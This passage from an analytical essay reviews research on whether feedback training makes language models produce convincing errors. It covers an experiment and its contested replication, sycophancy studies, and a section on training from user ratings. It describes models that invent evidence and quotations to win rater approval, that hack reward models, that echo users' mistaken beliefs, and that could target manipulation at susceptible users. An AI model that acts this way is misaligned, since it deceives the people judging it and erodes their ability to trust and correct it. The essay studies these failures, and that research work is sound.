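Wen and colleagues also note that they studied only two tasks and did not compare raters of different ability. Each rater gave a single verdict on whether the output was right, so the experiment can't show whether more detailed feedback, such as marking individual errors, would reduce the effect. Wen and colleagues expect the effect to extend to other tasks, since the same human weaknesses influence approval there. They warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may miss it because the same arguments can mislead them too.

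## The failed replication and the authors' reply

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found the flaws in the training code by accident. They had considered the experiment a clear demonstration of an old worry and wanted to repeat it with AI feedback instead of human feedback. When they ran the published code on the reading questions, the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the published results. But each model they trained gave the same letter for about 98% of the questions, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. They then tested the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released with the code. It answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which its developers had not known.

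The replication began in 2024, during Fluri's internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The reviewers contacted the original paper's first author late that year and again in June 2025, then published a post on the LessWrong forum on December 1, 2025. Another version, dated April 27, 2026, appeared in the blog post track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference where the original paper had appeared a year earlier. Only the forum version includes a reply from the original team. The conference version is also slightly bolder. The reviewers had conceded on the forum that their reruns were not comprehensive, and in the conference version they added that the bugs alone are enough to threaten the paper's conclusions.

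### Questions without the story

The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but during training the code gave the policy only the first 482, or roughly 360 words. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but that is still 8.5 times the limit the code set. Llama 3.1, which can take in 128,000 tokens, had come out a couple of months before the paper.

Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, compare the full and shortened stories and judge whether the shortened one still settled the question. It did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. (With the full text, GPT-4o picked the right answer 95% and 92% of the time, so it was a competent judge, if not a perfect one.) A model that gets the remaining 11.4% of the training questions right and guesses on the others has an expected accuracy of

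$$0.114+0.886\times0.5\approx 0.56$$

The starting model was already at about 52%, so even ideal training could have gained only about four points. GPT-4o applied a strict standard, requiring the shortened text to settle the answer unambiguously, so partial clues might have allowed a few points more. Still, correctness would have changed little under nearly any reward, so the finding that it barely changed is almost no evidence about feedback training.

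The shortened stories also weaken a control run in which Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness and saw it rise. If that run used the same shortened stories, correctness on the reading questions either rose only a little or rose because of clues in the opening paragraphs and the wording of the answers. The control may show that the algorithm worked, but it can't show that the policy had enough information to learn from.

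The reward model received the question, the two answer options, and the policy's answer and argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without the story, and the general one was trained on Chatbot Arena conversations. Without the story, a reward model can reward an argument for sounding good, but it can't tell a real quotation from an invented one. A policy that has only 360 words of a long story to quote from will often have to invent its evidence, and this reward did not discourage that.

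The experiment doesn't test the main objection to the case for convincing errors, which is that being right may be the easiest way to win approval. On most of these questions, the policy could be right only by luck, and the reward model could not have recognised a right answer. The experiment can therefore show that training can produce arguments that persuade people, but not that a model with access to the truth would become more persuasive instead of more accurate.

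The fixed letters also raise a statistical problem. Raters had judged only 50 questions on which the two versions of the model differed in correctness, and the reweighting used those 50 to represent all such questions. With two options, the versions differ in correctness exactly when they choose different letters. If the starting model answers "B" 88.5% of the time and the trained model almost always answers "B", they differ on roughly a tenth of the questions. If the trained model almost always answers "A" instead, they differ on nearly nine tenths, and those 50 questions determine most of the reported approval and evaluation error rates. In that case, the error rate of 58.5% with the task-specific reward would be uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. This assumes that the original trained models behaved like the reviewers' copies. The false positive rates are unaffected because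 they exclude those 50 questions.

### Programs cut short

The programming task has a milder version of the same fault. The code limited both the problem description and the finished program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues added a marker to the end of every description and found that the limit cut it off in roughly 30% of cases; elsewhere they report that about 35% of prompts were shortened.

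They suggest two ways these faults could have made the programs more misleading. A tight length limit favours dense code, which would explain why the trained model wrote fewer helper functions. A policy that receives only part of a problem may add branches for conditions the missing text might have contained, which would explain the tangled control flow. They tested neither idea, and wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the programming result.

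A rough calculation supports their doubt about the shortened prompts. Suppose the whole 18.3-point rise in the false positive rate came from problems with missing text, and that these made up 35% of the wrong programs. The rate on those problems would then have had to rise by

$$\frac{18.3}{0.35}\approx 52\ \text{points}$$

from about 30% to more than 80%, with no change on any other problem. If shortened prompts caused more failures and made up half of the wrong programs, the required rise would still be about 37 points. The limit on the length of programs is harder to dismiss, since it applied to every program. One could test it by repeating the training with a longer limit and checking whether the helper functions survive.

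Unlike the reward model for the reading questions, the grader for programs had the information it needed to judge answers, because it ran each program on two real tests. The policy could also produce correct programs, since the reviewers measured the released starting model at 35% correct. The programming result is therefore the better test of what happens when the policy is able to give right answers. Its weaknesses are that the reward imitated a known human blind spot and that the sample included only ten raters.

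### The repaired run

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, the reading questions with the general reward. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before it answered, whereas the original policy had to answer first and then defend its answer. Their new instructions for the reward model followed a design from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). In these instructions, they described a label on each quotation showing whether it matched the story word for word, and they told the reward model not to trust quotations that failed this check.

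With these changes, the same kind of training that was supposed to teach the model to mislead raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had slipped slightly. The trained policy also no longer favoured one letter.

Some of the gain may not come from better reading, though. According to the review's appendix, accuracy rose from 36% to 70% during training. Guessing would give 50%, so 36% suggests that some responses contained no usable answer. The reviewers report that responses sometimes reached the length limit before stating one, especially early on. In an extreme case, a policy might finish only 70% of its responses and get 70% of those right, for an accuracy of 49%. It could then reach 70% just by learning to finish every response. Chandna and colleagues attribute the low starting accuracy mostly to their limited fine-tuning before the feedback stage. Whatever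 combination of causes produced the gain, the repaired run shows no sign that training made the answers less accurate.

Because the repairs had all been made together, the reviewers did another run to separate their effects. It kept Llama 3.1, the reasoning and the other improvements, but shortened the policy's stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance. According to their note on the plots, the reward model's score increased during training in every condition.

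| | Shortened story for the policy, none for the reward model | Whole story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer first | Score rose, accuracy fell slightly | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Score rose, accuracy stayed near chance | Score rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

The two cells in the bottom row differ only in access to the story, so the large difference in accuracy between them is due to that access. This is the best evidence in the review, and it shows that the missing text was enough to keep even a better model from learning to answer correctly.

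The comparison within the left column is much harder to interpret. The model, the order of reasoning and answering, and the instructions for the reward model all changed. Chandna and colleagues also had to retune the learning rate and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which affects how far a policy can exploit its reward. Any of these changes might explain why accuracy no longer fell, but the missing story can't, because it was missing in both runs.

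The review's summary attributes the reward hacking in the original run entirely to the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. But when the reviewers put both faults back, they did not find reward hacking as they define it, which is a rising score together with falling accuracy. By that definition, the faults were not sufficient to produce it, and something about Llama 2 or the original prompts must have contributed.

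The definition is also too narrow, since a policy can hack its reward without becoming less accurate. By the usual standard, the run with Llama 3.1 and the shortened stories did show reward hacking, because the score rose while accuracy stayed near chance. Wen and colleagues had reported the same pattern, and their main claim was not that the model got worse at the questions. The run therefore supports the simpler criticism, that models with too little information learn to raise the score in other ways, better than it supports the claim that the effect vanished.

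The reviewers have a reasonable answer to part of this. If the fall in accuracy disappeared because the model changed, we should doubt that the original result extends to other models, and if it disappeared because the prompts were slightly more realistic, we should doubt that it extends to ordinary practice. They did not test which change was responsible, because each run with full stories took eight expensive processors about three days, and they could do only one at a time. They also doubt that Llama 2 would have hacked its reward to the same extent if it could have read the whole story, given how much there was to gain from being truthful. The table has no result for that combination. A run in which Llama 2 received the first 3,500 tokens of each story would have partly filled this gap.

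### The reply

Wen and colleagues stood by their claim. In their forum reply, they described the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to show a problem so that researchers can study it, and said that flawed supervision was part of the design. They had not prompted the model to deceive, fine-tuned it on deceptive behaviour or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that an exploitable reward does not by itself make misbehaviour intended, since every reward model trained on human preferences can be exploited. They also argued that their reward models' flaws differed enough from people's flaws that fooling people still counted as an unintended result.

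This argument has some merit. Leaving out the story doesn't specify invented statistics or one-sided quotation, and the policy had to learn those by itself. But the paper had applied a stricter standard to other work. It classed an experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues as intended sophistry because the researchers had crafted flawed rewards that guided the model towards known kinds of misbehaviour. A reward model that can judge only how an argument sounds is fairly similar to those rewards. If the omission was deliberate, the experiment is closer to intended sophistry, from which the paper had distinguished its own work. If it was an oversight, the sophistry was certainly unintended, but it came from a mistake in the set-up, and the paper had promised results from "standard, innocuous practices".

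The evidence suggests both a decision and an oversight. Withholding the story from the reward model seems deliberate, since the first author told the reviewers that the human judges in earlier work hadn't seen it either. Shortening the text so severely looks more like an oversight, because nobody had noticed the most visible symptom, a model that nearly always answers "B".

The claim about fine-tuning also needs a qualification. The starting model was trained to imitate arguments that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had collected for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The writers were mostly competitive debaters from New York University, and the researchers assigned each of them an answer to defend, which was wrong about half the time. Unless Wen and colleagues left those cases out, their starting model had been trained on skilled defences of wrong answers. This can't account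 for the change during feedback training, since both versions of the model had the same start. But the reward may have strengthened persuasive habits that the model already had, in a form that an ordinary assistant's training data would not contain.

The reply defends the shortened stories by saying that truncation is common in popular software for this kind of training, including TRLX, the library that the experiment used. It adds that large laboratories may have the computing power to train on long texts, but many other companies do not. This is surely true of truncation in general, but developers usually use it for the occasional input that is too long, and here it removed about nine tenths of a typical story. A developer who understood that most of the questions had become unanswerable would fix the problem or choose other questions.

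However, neither a capable research team nor the paper's early readers noticed the mistake, which is some evidence that the experiment is realistic in a weaker sense. Training pipelines contain mistakes, and one that deprives the model of information may lead to fluent, well-received answers instead of an obvious failure. Developers also train ordinary chatbots on many questions that the model can't answer from what it knows, and the experiment may fairly represent what happens with those questions.

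### Judges who cannot read everything

In the most substantial part of the reply, Wen and colleagues argued that a reward model without the article simulates real people realistically, because they can't read a long article to check every answer. They cited the studies by Khan and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues as precedents, because the judges in both had to answer questions about stories they could not read.

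Those judges had other help, however. In both studies the experts who argued had the full text, and the judges could ask questions. The judges could also see which quotations came word for word from the story, so a debater could choose a misleading quotation but could not pass off an invented one as genuine. Human judges who heard from a single adviser were right 78% of the time in the study by Khan and colleagues and 74% in the one by Michael and colleagues, although the adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues called this arrangement a worst-case variant of RLHF. The reward model in the 2024 experiment had less protection than that, because it could not verify quotations.

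But the human raters' results in the 2024 experiment give the reply some support. Even with the passage at hand, they judged the starting model's answers correctly only 57 to 59% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that people who saw only the question and the two options chose correctly 60% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different selections of questions and counted unsure answers differently. Even so, three minutes with a long story seems to have helped raters very little, so a reward model without the story may have been a reasonable imitation of a hurried rater.

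The repaired run goes too far in the opposite direction. Its reward model had the whole story, no time limit, and instructions to distrust any quotation that failed the check, which made it more like a patient editor than a paid rater with a queue of answers. If convincing errors arise because raters can't check everything, the repairs removed the cause along with the bugs. Ordinary practice lies between the two set-ups, and neither models it well. A fairer test would give the policy the whole story but train the reward model on judgments from people who had only a few minutes with the story.

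Readers of the paper could not evaluate these choices. Chandna and colleagues write that the paper doesn't mention them, which is right about the shortening of the stories and nearly right about the reward model. A table in the appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received the beginning of it, so the table doesn't show that the two models' inputs differed. The main text describes the dataset's long passages and presents the training as a standard pipeline, so a reader would naturally assume that the model had received the full passages it was answering questions about.

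Wen and colleagues closed by calling intention a spectrum and accepting that people may disagree about where to draw the line. They also think it is worth studying how details such as truncation affect how people are deceived. That describes well what their experiment turned out to do, but it is a smaller claim than the one in the paper.

### Errors that remain when accuracy improves

None of this invalidates the measurements on people, which Chandna and colleagues neither repeated nor disputed. The faults in the code explain the direction training took, and probably the size of the effect, but they don't make the trained model's arguments any less convincing. The experiment still shows that persuasive habits learned from a reward model can carry over to people who have more information than the reward model had.

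The study by Khan and colleagues offers some independent support. Its advisers could read the full stories, so shortened stories had no part in the result. A single adviser generated several arguments and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. As this selection became stronger, advisers defending wrong answers gained more from it than advisers defending right ones, and the accuracy of the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, declined. But the advisers were told to defend a given answer, so they could not respond to the pressure by switching to the right one, and the judge was a model, not a person.

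Chandna and colleagues argue that exploiting the reward model is an important precondition for misleading people, so a run without reward hacking gives little cause for concern. This doesn't follow, because a policy can become more accurate overall while its remaining mistakes become harder to recognise, and its reasoning and well-chosen quotations could contribute to both. The repaired run's results cover accuracy and the reward model's score, but nobody showed its answers to raters.

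Figures from the two studies give an idea of what is at stake. The repaired run began with 51% of its answers wrong and ended with 28% wrong. Suppose that raters would have accepted wrong answers at the rates from the original experiment with the general reward, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. The share of all answers that were wrong and accepted would have been

$$0.51\times0.467\approx0.24\ \text{ before training,}\qquad 0.28\times0.702\approx0.20\ \text{ after training.}$$

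Even with the full increase in persuasiveness, people would have come away with slightly fewer false beliefs. The false positive rate would have to reach about 85% to cancel the gain in accuracy. But someone who relied on raters to catch the remaining errors would be much worse off, because the raters would miss 70% of them instead of 47%. Whether the repaired run was an improvement depends on which of these effects matters more, and on the false positive rate, which might have risen a great deal or not at all.

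Measuring it would take more work than in 2024, because there are fewer questions that a more accurate model gets wrong both before and after training. With 28% of the final answers wrong, finding 100 such questions would require a pool of at least 360 questions, or about 700 if the errors before and after training were unrelated.

The reviewers claim less than "failed replication" suggests. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and consider the risk plausible for future models. They say it has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, which they treat as a different case from paid raters. They object to using this experiment as evidence that standard training on raters' judgments makes models mislead raters to anything like the reported extent, and they are right about the reading questions.

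## How much of the effect comes from feedback training

Even a flawless rerun of the 2024 experiment would not show how much feedback training contributes to the convincing errors of finished chatbots. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), AI tools may invent less than they used to, but they present their remaining mistakes in polished, confident language. That tone could have come from any stage of training, including training on the original text or on the example answers.

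Researchers who found that chatbots overstate scientific findings had the same difficulty. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* suggests two possible causes. The models may have copied the habit from their training texts, since human experts also generalise too broadly, or the people who help fine-tune them may prefer answers that sound helpful and widely applicable. Newer models overstated more than older ones, which fits both explanations.

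### Three versions of one model

To blame approval training for errors that are harder to catch, a researcher would need at least three versions of the same model. One is the model just before feedback training, when it can already follow instructions. Another has gone through approval training. The last has had the same amount of further training from the same starting point, but with a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. People would then judge the questions that all three versions got wrong. If $F$ is the false positive rate, the total change splits into two parts:

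$$F_{\text{approval}}-F_{\text{start}}=\big(F_{\text{other}}-F_{\text{start}}\big)+\big(F_{\text{approval}}-F_{\text{other}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of any further training, and the second is the additional effect of training on approval. Suppose people accept 40% of wrong answers at the start, 60% after approval training, and 52% after the other training. Approval then accounts for 8 points of the 20-point increase. A researcher who compared only the starting version with the approval-trained one would have attributed all 20 points to approval.

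The third version, trained only for correctness, matters because that training can also make solutions harder to check. The 2024 experiment included such a version as a control, trained on true correctness, but the shortened stories weaken that comparison. All three versions share the same scale and pre-training, so neither can explain differences between them. Studies of finished models cannot rule out those explanations in this way.

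### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience collaboration. They called a model "raw" if it had only been pre-trained and "shaped-up" if its developers had then trained it on instructions or human feedback, or had filtered its outputs. They sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals, excuses and text that isn't an answer to anything.

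The larger, shaped-up models gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, but wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance. In the GPT family, avoidance dropped sharply between GPT-3 ada, the smallest model, and text-davinci-003. It rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. As questions got harder, avoidance rarely increased faster than wrong answers did.

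Difficulty here is people's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the percentage of people who would fail. In a second study, participants recruited online judged whether the models' answers were right. The last column of the table gives the difficulty range in which the models made few errors and people caught most of them.

| Task | Questions | An easier and a harder example, with difficulty | Safe range |
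|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | 24427 + 7120 (35); a 22-digit plus a 20-digit number (99) | Easy sums only |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | "efe" (18); the letters of "acknowledgements" (97) | Wider than for sums |
| Geography | 2,341 | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92); within 39 km of Akil (nearly 100) | None |
| Science | about 1,540 | What light does in a diamond (37); missing reagents in a chemical reaction (nearly 100) | None |
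| Reformatting information | 730 | Finding the domain in an email address (39); listing a patient's drugs in order (65) | None |

Anagrams are hard to solve but easy to check by comparing the letters. Checking an answer about the city near Akil takes a map and a list of populations. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that participants typically accepted between 10 and 40% of the wrong answers. They could tell which questions were hard but still didn't reject enough of the answers. The models also failed some easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, though GPT-4 was nearly perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

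A model that avoids fewer questions can mislead people more often even if its errors are no more convincing. Suppose a raw model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its shaped-up successor gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. If people accept 25% of the wrong answers from each model, the false positive rate is the same, but they form 5 false beliefs from the first and about 11 from the second. This is a real harm, but it differs from what Wen and colleagues measured when they compared wrong answers to the same questions.

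Training on human approval could well contribute to the effect. Zhou and colleagues note that feedback training has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, and raters approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a guess wins approval $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.3=36\%$ of the time. If raters approve of "I don't know" less often than that, training favours the guess.

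But we can't tell from the study how much of the fall is due to approval, because the models differed in so many other ways. Ada has 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and text-davinci-003 has 175 billion, so the steepest part of the decline coincides with both a 500-fold increase in size and a change in training. Comparing only the 175-billion-parameter models doesn't solve this. The first two shaped-up ones, text-davinci-001 and 002, learned by imitating human demonstrations and top-quality model outputs, and only text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

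The LLaMA and BLOOM families are more useful because they include nine pairs of raw and shaped-up models with identical pre-training. But six of the pairs are BLOOM models, and the shaped-up versions were only fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks, not trained on human approval. Zhou and colleagues saw the same general pattern in this family, so teaching a model to follow instructions is apparently enough to replace avoidance with wrong answers. This is not very surprising, because raw models often "avoid" a question by rambling, which instruction training is meant to stop. The three LLaMA pairs did involve RLHF, but it was combined with supervised fine-tuning and safety training.

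Size also has an effect of its own, since the share of wrong answers among raw models grew considerably with the computing power used to train them. Zhou and colleagues plot the participants' mistakes against difficulty, so their results don't show whether people found a shaped-up model's errors harder to spot than a raw model's.

Outside experts raised other doubts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner thought few people use chatbots for anagrams or long additions. Pablo Haya Coll pointed out that the models dated from 2023, and found that OpenAI's newer o1-preview did noticeably better on the paper's example prompts. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but called them anecdotal. All of those models are now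 several generations old, so the study is better evidence about how the pattern arose than about what chatbots do today.

### What people and reward models preferred

Another way to look for the cause is to examine what the training rewards. Most of this work concerns sycophancy. Ethan Perez and colleagues built an influential test for it in 2022. Each prompt introduces an invented person with a biography and opinions, then asks the model to choose between two answers to a question about politics, philosophy or language research. A model that sides with the person much more than half the time is echoing them. Perez and colleagues suspected that flaws in human preferences caused this. But Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy tends to rise with model size as well as after preference training, and that most of the evidence is observational.

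Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first showed that sycophancy also occurs outside artificial prompts. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

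They then examined the human judgments used to train such models. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer people had preferred, and was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

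Sharma and colleagues tested convincing errors more directly in a further experiment, in which a model wrote persuasive replies agreeing with each of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, so when they preferred an agreeing reply, it was because it had persuaded them rather than flattered them.

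The researchers also had a model write 4,096 sycophantic replies to each misconception and used the reward model to choose the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply failed to correct the error about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have failed only 25% of the time, when none of the replies refuted the misconception. The reward model therefore passed over a truthful reply for about half of the hardest misconceptions.

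This makes it very plausible that approval training *can* reward persuasive falsehoods. Its effect on Claude 2 is less clear. During reinforcement learning, the model became more inclined to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, but it was already sycophantic when that stage began. When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to choose among up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured went down. They argue that a reward that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have trained it out. That seems right, but it shows only that the training failed to remove sycophancy, which is a much weaker claim than that the training created it.

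Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than the early results implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a failure. They graded answers in three human preference datasets by how strongly each endorsed the user's claim, and by whether the claim deserved endorsement. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer won, minus the share in which the less agreeable one won.

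| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Excluding those ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This is close to a 60–40 split, which strong optimization can in theory turn into an almost complete preference. However, much of the agreement was deserved, and where it was not, the datasets showed opposite preferences. Community Alignment, which samples annotators across five countries, slightly favoured answers that challenged invalid moral claims. So the bias depends a good deal on who judges and what they are asked to do.

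Chatbot Arena also supplied the comparisons for the general reward in the 2024 experiment. Its voters' preference for answers that agree with the user can hardly explain that result, because the reading questions included no user opinion.

Preference data shows only what training rewards, so measuring the effect on a model requires changing the judge and training again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this on a small scale with automated judges. They trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness, and compared it with one whose instructions played those values down. The first model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* describes a more drastic version,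 in which models learned to lie after training by an evaluator who made systematic mistakes. These experiments support a causal link from the judge's errors to the model's, but they don't establish how large the effect is in ordinary training.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about training stages in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used three small models whose developers had released a copy from every major stage: SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. They gave each copy three tests, on which higher scores mean more sycophancy. In SycEval, a model answers a mathematical or medical question and then faces a rebuttal. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a right answer into a wrong one. The second test is the one by Perez and colleagues. The third, ELEPHANT,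 uses requests for personal advice and similar messages, and measures how often the model comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test and model | Raw model | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
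| Perez, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the model trained only on imitation scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four, and left one unchanged. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of about 0.3 points. The ELEPHANT scores rose much more during imitation training, by 27 to 35 points over the raw model.

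This is strong evidence against the common view that sycophancy comes from preference training, at least in these models. The 92% figure makes the case look a little stronger than it is, because it counts the raw model's existing sycophancy as an effect of imitation. Tülu 3 on the Perez test has the lowest figure of the nine. Its score rose by 19.9 points from the raw model to the end of preference training, and preference training supplied 7.2 of those points, or 36%. Preference training cut the share of answers that went against the user by nearly half, from 15.2% to 8.0%.

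Some larger changes also cancel out in the averages. Part of ELEPHANT consists of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that these posters did. Preference training raised the share of OLMo 3's replies that comforted them from 74.0% to 87.6%, and lowered the share that accepted their version of events from 87.7% to 70.5%.

The largest single increase after imitation training came from a stage that used no preferences. OLMo 3's score on the Perez test rose by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking answers against a known standard. Nobody has explained this increase, and it is a good reason to insist on a control run before concluding that approval training caused a change that followed it.

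Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguishes sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, and measured how far each dataset lies along it. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets were collections of example answers for imitation. The models also saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during imitation as during preference training, though this is a crude guide to influence because the two stages use their examples differently. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data also pushed towards sycophancy to some extent.

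### Agreeing with users and convincing raters

Sycophancy scores can't show what causes convincing errors, because they measure whether a model agrees with the user, not whether people believe its answers. If a user with no opinion asks about a drug, a model might give a wrong dose and support it with an invented study. That answer may convince nearly everyone, but it isn't sycophantic. SycEval also counts it as a failure when a model gets a sum right and then switches to a wrong answer after the user objects, even if the correct working is still on the page and anyone who reads it can see the error.

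In Yang and colleagues' tests, language models did the scoring, and no person judged whether an answer was true. Many of the questions have no true answer because they ask for political opinions or personal advice. Even on SycEval, the score would have stayed the same if preference training had made each wrong answer far better argued without changing the number of wrong answers. Conversely, a model that gives way to its users less often might also argue for its remaining errors less skilfully.

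The result weakens the argument in one respect. Sycophancy was the best-documented fault that people reward and models display, and many researchers thought models displayed it because people rewarded it. In these three models, most of the sycophancy was there before their training used anyone's preferences. The same could be true of the habits that made wrong answers convincing in 2024, such as inventing evidence, which the starting model already did.

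### Preference training in open models and large laboratories

The preference stage that Yang and colleagues tested is also milder than the one in the original predictions. All three models learned from preferences through direct preference optimization or a close variant. This method takes a fixed collection of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. It uses no separate reward model, and the model being trained doesn't generate new answers in search of a higher score. The predictions were about that search, which can find weaknesses in the judge that no answer in the original collection exploited. Developers of open models also often use another AI model to choose the preferred answers, so the pairs may not contain human raters' mistakes.

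Large laboratories may use more optimization, more human feedback or better raters than were used for the three open models, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell. The open models are also small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The results for Claude 2 come from inside a large laboratory and involve reinforcement learning against a reward model, but they date from 2023 and are mixed.

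Imitation may also carry the effects of approval training from one model to another. Much of the imitation data in these recipes came from frontier models that had been through preference training. If those models had learned an ingratiating or overconfident style from human raters, SmolLM3 could have picked it up by copying them, and the effect would appear under imitation in the table. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. As a first check, they scored a Stanford dataset of human preferences along their sycophancy direction. It scored lower than both the imitation data and the preference data, which is mild evidence against the idea.

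Researchers could already make much of the missing comparison, because OLMo 3's checkpoints are public. They could collect questions that the model gets wrong both before and after its preference stage, and pay people to judge the two sets of answers under a time limit. To test the stronger form of feedback training, they could run reinforcement learning twice from the same imitation-trained checkpoint, once with a reward model trained on hurried human judgments and once with rewards based on whether the answers are correct.

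## Training on the approval of users instead of paid raters

Several companies now also train on unpaid ratings from users, who tap a thumbs-up or a heart on an answer. These reactions are scarce. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart, though they still collected 100,000 such messages for a single reward model.

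A user knows better than any rater what the question was meant to achieve, but is a weaker judge in most other respects. Raters usually follow written instructions, which may tell them to penalise inaccuracy, while users react to whatever pleases them. Users often ask because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to check the response against. They also react immediately, before they can find out whether a recommended product works or a flight time is correct, and they may enjoy hearing that their plan is good.

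A model has more information about a user than about a paid rater, because the user's own messages reveal a good deal about the person judging the answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

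An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a share $g$ of people are easily misled. They approve a misleading reply 90% of the time and a sound one 30% of the time, while everyone else approves the misleading reply 10% of the time and the sound one 80%. A model that can't tell people apart gains from misleading them only if

$$0.6\,g>0.7\,(1-g),\qquad\text{that is, if } g>54\%.$$

A model that can tell susceptible users from the rest gains $0.6g$ in overall approval by misleading only the susceptible ones, however few they are. If they make up 2% of users, approval rises from 79.0% to 80.2%. The gain is small, and real training might never produce this behavior.

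### Simulated users with a weakness

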